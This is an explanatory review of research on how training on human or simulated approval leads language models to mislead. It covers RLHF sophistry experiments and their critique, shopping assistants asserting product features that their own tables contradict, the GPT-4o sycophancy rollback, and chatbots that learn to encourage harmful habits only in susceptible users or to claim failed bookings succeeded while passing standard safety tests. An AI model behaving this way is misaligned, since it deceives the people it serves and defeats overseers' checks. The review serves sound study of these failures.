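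Wen and colleagues built a stronger version of the probe and tried many settings. Even the best setting did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. They conclude that a method that detects intended sophistry may fail on unintended sophistry, so researchers shouldn't test detectors only on models they have deliberately corrupted.

The probe may have failed because the model had no internal sign that its program was faulty. The sleeper agent, by contrast, behaves differently when its trigger appears, and that switch can leave a trace in its activity for a probe to find. The result doesn't show that the model knew it was misleading anyone and hid the fact.

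### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll began *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) by trying to build on the experiment. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward and found the same pattern: the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions. The original team had not known about this.

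The cause appeared to be a setting in the code that cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, enough for far more of each story but not for a whole one of average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had no clear answer in the shortened version. GPT-4o was a reasonable but imperfect judge, since it could answer at least 92% of the questions from the full stories.

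These figures leave very little room for accuracy to improve. If a model answered correctly whenever the shortened story contained the answer, which is about 12% of the time, and guessed between two options otherwise, its accuracy would be 12% plus half of 88%, or 56%. The original model started at about 52%, so even perfect reading would have gained it only about four points. The flat accuracy in the reading task is therefore weak evidence about whether RLHF favours persuasion over truth. The model trained on true correctness did improve, presumably by using the few answerable questions or hints in the wording of the options.

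The reward models had even less information, because the code gave them only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, not the story. They could learn which arguments sounded convincing but could not check quotations or facts, so training did not penalize the model for making up a quotation.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table in the paper does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, although that model did receive the beginning of each story, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

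The task also required the model to pick an option and argue for it, and didn't allow it to reply that the excerpt lacked the answer. If a model can't find the answer but must defend one to a judge who can't check it, it can improve only by arguing better.

### Training with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which could handle the longer text. They also told the model to reason before answering, whereas the model in the original experiment had answered first and then justified its answer. Finally, they gave the reward model clearer instructions and a marker that distinguished genuine quotations from invented ones.

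After the repair, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The repaired model also stopped favouring one letter. Its training curve rises from 36% to 70%, but part of that rise came from learning to finish, because early on the model often ran out of space before it gave an answer.

Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and instructions but went back to giving the model shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full story. But the sign of "reward hacking" they were looking for, accuracy falling as the reward rose, no longer appeared.

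This second result counts against Chandna and colleagues' own claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original run. The text was still missing in the ablation, yet the reward hacking disappeared, so the newer model or the new instructions must have contributed. They could not test these two changes separately because each run occupied eight specialised processors for about three days and they could do only one run at a time. They argue that either explanation makes the original finding look fragile, since it would depend on one older model or on details of the instructions.

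Their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises, is also narrower than the behaviour in dispute. Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, which this definition would not count as reward hacking. The ablation therefore doesn't show that a newer model without the story would have stopped misleading people.

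### What the critics did not test

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. A model can become both more accurate and more misleading if it gives fewer wrong answers but supports them with more convincing arguments.

Suppose the repaired training had raised the false positive rate as much as the original did, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, at 49% accuracy, 51 answers in 100 would be wrong and reviewers would accept 24 of them. After it, at 72% accuracy, 28 would be wrong and reviewers would accept 20. The share of errors that reviewers accept would have risen by half, but they would end up with slightly fewer false beliefs. In the original experiment, with the same false positive rates, accepted errors rose from about 22 in 100 answers to 35. So even if the rise in the false positive rate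 persisted after the repair, it would do much less harm wherever training also makes the model more accurate.

The critics also didn't rerun the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model. They see no reason why the task-specific reward would avoid the problem, since that reward model was never given the stories. In the programming experiment, they found that the code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model that loses points for running out of space may learn to write dense code that is harder to read, even without any pressure to mislead. Still, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

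The programming task now seems to be the stronger half of the evidence. The model received about two-thirds of the puzzles in full, and the training score came from running the programs, so it didn't depend on any missing text. However, the task had ten reviewers and a p-value just under the usual threshold, and the researchers wrote its training score themselves as a stand-in for human ratings.

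### The original authors' reply

The original authors stand by their claim. Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors regard the flaws in the reward models as part of the design, because real reviewers also have limited information. In a longer written reply, the original authors say that someone with a few minutes can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model that never sees the article imitates such a person. Earlier research on supervising AI systems had also used QuALITY with judges who couldn't read the passage.

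They add that they never instructed or trained the model to deceive, and never rewarded deception as such. If every training process with an exploitable reward counted as intentional, ordinary RLHF would too. They think of intention as a matter of degree. On the shortened stories, they say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a biology term for a simple case that researchers create to study a problem.

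The reply's strongest point is about the reward model. People do rate answers about documents they haven't read, and the theory of reviewers who see only part of what happened predicts trouble in that situation. But the comparison with earlier research is imperfect, because the judges in the study that supplied the task-specific verdicts had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine and, in some versions, an opponent who argued for the other answer.

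The reply is weaker on the model that was being trained. Research on supervision usually assumes a system that has more information than its reviewer. Here the model was given a few hundred words of the story, while the people who later judged it had the whole text. Cutting the story removed information the model needed to be right, which is different from imitating a busy reviewer. A developer who noticed this would normally try to fix it.

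Calling the experiment a model organism is also a concession, because the paper had claimed that sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and had contrasted its methods with studies that engineer the behaviour. A model organism can show that a mechanism works, but not how often it operates in ordinary training.

### How much of the finding survives?

The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the facts. Both accept that the reward model had no access to the story, and the critics reproduced the rising reward and declining accuracy with the original code. The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback. But they reject the experiment as a measurement of how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

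They are right on that point about the reading task. Its results show what can happen when the system can't find the right answer and the source of its reward can't recognise one. Such situations occur, and the online shop's assistant would be in one if it had no access to the payment records and the manager who rated its report couldn't read code. But these situations are a special case, and effect sizes such as the 24-point rise in false positives shouldn't be applied to systems that can look up the answer.

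The distinction between intended and unintended sophistry also matters less than it seems. Nobody seems to have wanted a model that misleads, and a training process can have this fault whether its developers chose the limits on information or overlooked them. Developers who overlooked them are also less likely to look for the consequences. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs by hand may miss the problem, because they can be fooled like any other reviewer.

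A better test would combine the strengths of the two studies by training a model that can see the full text and then asking people with limited time to judge its answers. The original paper also lists some limitations: it covered only two kinds of task, did not compare reviewers of different ability, and asked only whether answers were right or wrong, when more detailed feedback might have been harder to exploit.

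### Assistants that know the answer

The reading experiment does not show what happens when the system has the facts and the reviewer does not. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case using shopping assistants. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

In their test, a customer asks for a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant sees a table of each product's features, but the customer sees only prices. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest product, the one the customer would most like to have the feature. In a third of the cases the product had the feature, in another third it lacked it, and in the rest the table didn't show whether it had the feature. They recorded how often the assistant said that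 the product had the feature, before and after training on customers' satisfaction.

| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures, which are for Llama 3 8B, imply that when the assistant made the claim, the table supported it 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. That is hardly better than the 33% a customer could have assumed without asking. Satisfaction rose anyway, and more than 80% of responses earned the top rating.

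The model might have become confused about the products, or it might have stopped reporting what its table said. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probabilities it gave to its answers as a measure of belief. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

index = 1 − |corr(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a statement, and y is 1 if it asserts the statement to the customer and 0 if it denies it. Suppose the model gives four televisions probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of having 8K resolution. If it asserts that the first two have it and denies that the others do, the correlation between p and y is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also asserts that the third has it, the index is 0.35. If it asserts this of only the first and the last, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the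 index is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

Training raised the index by about 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still mostly tracked the truth but had become less committed to telling it. The reading experiment could not show this, because a model that has read only the start of a story has little truth to report.

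They also tested for subtler forms of deception. The largest increase, of 57.8 points, was in "paltering", which means saying things that are literally true but leave a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. A reviewer who checks each sentence for errors would find none. On a scale where a suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards.

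However, the ratings came from another model rather than from people. The trained models were taken from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, chose a product and said which of two conversations it preferred. It gave this feedback before finding out whether the product was suitable. A real shopper might be more suspicious, so the experiment shows how a model responds to an uninformed rater but not how easily it would fool a person.

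The shopping task was also designed to create a strong incentive to mislead, since good news about the cheapest product pleases the customer most and the customer can't check it. When the researchers tested the same trained models on other material, the effects were much smaller. The four misleading habits they measured each increased by about 8 to 10 points across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by 4 to 10 points on political questions. Another language model counted these habits, and people who marked a sample of the responses for them agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The model's labels matched the majority judgment of these people 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the habit, so the large changes in the shopping task are more trustworthy than the small ones elsewhere.

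Evidence from publicly released models is more limited. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six such models, some trained only on examples and others also on preferences, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups faked an answer to a harmful request (p = .44).

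## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' approval?

The shopping assistants learned to please simulated customers, but companies also train chatbots on the reactions of real ones. Users and paid annotators can approve of the same message for different reasons. Annotators usually follow guidelines, which may tell them to check facts, and they often judge answers to somebody else's question. Users rate messages without guidelines, and often react to what a chatbot says about their own plans, work or relationships. If a chatbot calls a man's business plan brilliant, he may approve because he enjoys the praise, while an annotator has no stake in the plan. He will probably also rate the message before he finds out whether the plan works.

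The model also knows more about a user than about an annotator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to treat some of them differently. Companies still have good reasons to want users' feedback, since it is free and comes from the people they are trying to serve.

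### Training on hearts

Meta tried training a model on the heart emojis that users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can attach to messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each. All three versions learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety, which the researchers had fitted to annotators' judgements. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

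| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users therefore preferred the version with the largest weight on hearts, though annotators would probably have liked it less. The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, because users rarely react to messages.

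The trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version with the largest weight sometimes said it on every turn. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, which is harder to notice than repeated goodbyes. Hearts alone would therefore give a developer little protection against false answers that users like.

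### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, the first on 29 April (VentureBeat, 2025) and the second on 2 May.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together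 they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was wrong.

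The A/B test could hardly have settled the question. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These are mostly forms of approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so a flattering model and a better one could both do well. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so their standard didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

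OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery or regret acting on it. But at Meta, new users who gave a larger share of hearts were also more likely to be active a week later, so continued use may not be an independent check.

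The accounts do not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives figures or describes a training run without that data.

### When does training make a model more agreeable?

Researchers had linked sycophancy to people's preferences well before this update. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia describe that finding and work out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic than it was before training.

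Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. If training fully optimises the RLHF objective given earlier, this share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over its other answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. The reward model's score is r, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model becomes more sycophantic on this prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

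Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, β is 0.1, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points more than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reviewers then choose the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. But m₁ is 2.72 times m₀, so training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 54%. If the gap is 0.2 points, reviewers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the share rises to 76%. A slight preference in the ratings can therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal.

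Real scores vary within each group. When training changes the model only slightly, the group with the higher average score becomes more common, but under stronger training, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine which group does.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average scores back to reviewers' choices. Let P be the probability that a reviewer prefers a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the choices exactly, a perfectly fitted reward model favours agreement on average when

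B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

is positive, where the average covers all such pairs. This is different from asking which kind of answer wins more often. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against an especially good tenth one. They win 54% of all comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, so the reward model favours corrections on average. A few excellent corrections can thus outweigh a mild general taste for agreement.

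The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

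Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Users who give a thumbs-up are normally rating answers to their own prompts. The researchers have not tested this idea, but it is a reason to expect more sycophancy from training on users' feedback than on independent annotators' feedback.

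They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is β · log(m₁/m₀), or 0.1 points in the first example. Developers would need an automatic way to recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and training could produce answers that escape detection.

### What flattery does to users' judgement

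Users can also want approval for something they have done, and then there may be no false statement to correct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that the writer of each post was at fault, but the models' replies contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases on average.

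The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a chatbot's answer. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, the researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot endorsed the person's actions. Participants then answered questions on 7-point scales.

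| Effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore favour the version that left people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the effect. Differences in personality, demographics and attitudes to AI did not explain it.

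The first experiment comes closest to measuring understanding, because readers of the forum had agreed that the person was at fault. In the second, some participants may have been in the right, so greater confidence was not necessarily a mistake. Both experiments measured what people said they would do. They also compared two chatbots with each other, so they don't show how much either one changed what people would have thought on their own.

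*Science* published a longer version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in March 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They report that, across the 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models in the 2025 version were all available by October 2025, so its results can't show whether newer models flatter users less.

### Learning which users to mislead

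Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users to find out whether a model could learn to mislead only the users who reward it. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, another language model rated them as a user might, and training favoured the best-rated conversations over the worst. The conversations included therapy-style chats about harmful habits, attempts to book tickets, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

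The main chatbot, Llama 3 8B, had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, it learned harmful habits within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted to be told to give in. When the booking software failed, it told users their tickets were booked, because users could see its messages but not the error.

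The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful habits. The others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the profiles differed in other ways, without words like "gullible".

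Several safeguards failed at least partly:

- **Safety training.** The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into each round. This had little effect on the therapy chats, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data.
- **Filtering.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.
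- **Standard tests.** Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% of users susceptible, they showed no difference at all from the original model. Adding safety training even improved the scores while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

The tests probably failed because they contained few prompts resembling the conversations in which the chatbot had learned to misbehave. Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because when the researchers asked the trained chatbot to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

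Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, so the 2% doesn't estimate how many real people would reward such advice. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority would. That is reasonable as a warning, but every simulated conversation received a rating, whereas only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Such sparse feedback might make it harder for a real model to learn about a small group. OpenAI did report that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

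### Competing for an audience

Users may also reward false claims when a chatbot addresses them as customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. In the simplest form of training, the models learned to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second form, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

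The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% against the untrained model would mean no gain. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation, and the researchers had people check the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgments.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
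| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. But in sales, the increases amounted to only three or four more pitches with false claims in every thousand, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less accurate while hardly gaining any approval, so gaining approval may not explain every increase in false claims.

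The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look larger and more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, with deceptive pitches rising from 2.3% to 2.6% of all pitches.

Simulated audiences can predict real people's preferences quite well. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience chose it 55.9% of the time. People were asked which description would make them more likely to buy the product, so their answers confirm that training made the pitches more appealing. The study didn't test whether they believed the invented details or would have kept approving after learning they were false.

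## What could be rewarded instead of approval?

A shopper who likes an AI model's sales pitch for a watch may not know that the model invented the silicone case mentioned in the pitch. Before rewarding the model, the developers could check the pitch against the product's specifications. They could also ask the shopper for a rating after the watch arrives, or ask her what comes with the watch and grade her answer. Researchers have tried versions of all three methods, which depend less on a first impression of the message than an ordinary rating does.

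### Correct answers that people cannot check

The simplest replacement for approval is a verifiable reward, a training score that a program computes by checking the answer. A model trained this way gets no extra reward for persuading a reviewer, though it also gets none for being clear. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, training on true correctness raised the false positive rate much less than training on a flawed score did.

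In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

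The researchers then gave people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people took longer to judge the trained model's solutions than the starting model's and made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to check.

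This test measures legibility, meaning how easily a reader or a weaker model can follow and check reasoning. It comes closer to measuring understanding than a rating does. Half of the solutions were right and half were wrong, so someone who approved everything would have scored 50%. The 45-second limit may have exaggerated the effect, because it is too short to read a long solution carefully.

### The prover-verifier game

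Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions checkable by adding a second model to the training, which runs in rounds. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are right. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In its helpful role, the prover is rewarded for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role, for wrong ones that do.

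1. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. They use the Bradley-Terry formula, with true correctness in place of a reviewer's choice.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, including the deceptions that worked, to the verifier's training material. Then they start again with fresh copies of both models.

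The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem, all in the same role. For each solution, V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch. A solution that scores at or below the average earns a reward of −1. A solution that scores above it earns V′ if it fits the role and −V′ if it doesn't.

| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
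| Right | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a mildly convincing wrong solution therefore loses less than an unconvincing right one. The researchers chose this deliberately. They also tried a reward that counted the verifier's score only when the solution fitted the role, but it worked worse. They suspect the helpful and sneaky solutions soon developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning much about correctness.

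Here the verifier commits first and the prover looks for its weaknesses, whereas in the prosecutor's example the system committed to a rule and the reviewer responded. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game has a stable outcome exactly when some verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every wrong solution that a sneaky prover could write. Their proof assumes that the provers can compute anything, which no language model can do. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, which also reports training models with such protocols, claims that Kirchner and colleagues' protocol has important theoretical limitations.

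The method partly worked. In a trial with 75 people and 15,983 judgements, readers became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. These people had supplied no training data, so what made a solution easy for a small model to check also made it easy for a person to check.

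Training became unstable and produced nonsense when the verifier was a tenth as large as the one in the main experiment. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers hadn't tuned their settings for either case, but a developer who wants to use this method probably has to find a suitable size difference between the prover and the verifier by trial and error.

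The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Its errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. But this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. The same pilot included a prover rewarded only by the verifier's score, the setup closest to ordinary RLHF in these experiments. In each round the researchers trained this prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right. Retraining the verifier made it harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions.

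### The price of legibility

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. OpenAI says the game achieved half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone.

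If a more legible model is less accurate, the lost accuracy can cancel what readers gain from legibility. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and people misjudge 20% of its solutions, while a more legible model is right 60% of the time and people misjudge only 10% of its solutions. Suppose also that people err equally often on right and wrong solutions. Out of 100 solutions from the first model, people accept 4 of the 20 wrong ones and 64 of the 80 right ones. Out of 100 from the legible model, they accept 4 of the 40 wrong ones and 54 of the 60 right ones.

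Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated the tax, because they had required the same text to serve as the model's working and as its proof. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into something checkable. Kim and Lee built such a pair, training a solver only to get the right answer and a translator to rewrite each solution, with a penalty if the answer changed. On test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time. That prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may be another main cause of the tax.

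The solver is still wrong 43% of the time, and the translator has to keep the wrong answers. When the solution is wrong, Kim and Lee's formula takes a flat 2 points from every version that the verifier scores below average. Versions above the average lose more the more convincing they are, but never as much as 2 points, because the translator writes four versions at a time and none of the four can score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. The formula therefore always gives a fairly convincing version of a wrong answer more reward than an unconvincing one. The translations became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not have people judge them, so it is unclear whether people could tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

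### Do reward models favour legible reasoning?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give reason to doubt that a developer could skip the game and rely on an ordinary reward model to favour legible reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave a small model the beginning of a chain of thought, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. The small model's average accuracy over these lengths is the "transfer utility". For example, if it fails with a quarter or half of the text and succeeds with three-quarters or all of it, the transfer utility is 50%.

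On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, reward-model scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility, with correlations between −0.09 and +0.02 for individual chains of thought. Keeping the highest-scored of 16 chains would change transfer utility by between −0.16 and +0.04 standard deviations, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling. A reward model that scored each reasoning step did no better at the level of whole models.

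More accurate models also tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, with 81% of its answers right, but came 11th of the 12 for transfer utility. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an exception, coming third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. Longer chains of thought generally helped small models more, and Kimi's were among the longest. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking of the models, which stayed similar after the researchers allowed for it (a correlation of 0.73).

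Finishing someone's reasoning is a different task from finding a mistake in it, so Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in some of the chains of thought and asked small models to judge them. On mathematics problems, when the small models flagged reasoning as wrong, they were more often correct if it came from a model with high transfer utility (a correlation of 0.90 across models). On science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They think the small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning. The study had no human readers.

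### Why recent models can be hard to read

A person may struggle with text that a small model handles easily. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that earlier psychological research had linked to difficulty in people. These included relative clauses without "that" ("the fix the assistant wrote"), strings of nouns ("payment retry failure report"), nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), and lifeless subjects with verbs meant for living things ("the test swallows the error"). They also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, and how often two neighbouring words formed a pair absent from a large sample of human text.

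They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and four of Anthropic's Claude models. All nine used rare word sequences, and lifeless subjects with such verbs, more often than people did. Most also stacked more nouns and put linked words farther apart.

The human comparison texts included film subtitles and school essays, so they differed from the chatbots' texts in content as well as style. Clark and colleagues therefore also translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. For almost all nine models, the originals contained more rare word pairs than the paraphrases. For most, they also contained more nouns used as verbs and more relative clauses without "that". Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so it would probably simplify many texts.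 But the differences in word pairs were small or absent for two Llama models and for an Olmo model without further training. They grew as Olmo models received more training, and were largest for the version trained to reason.

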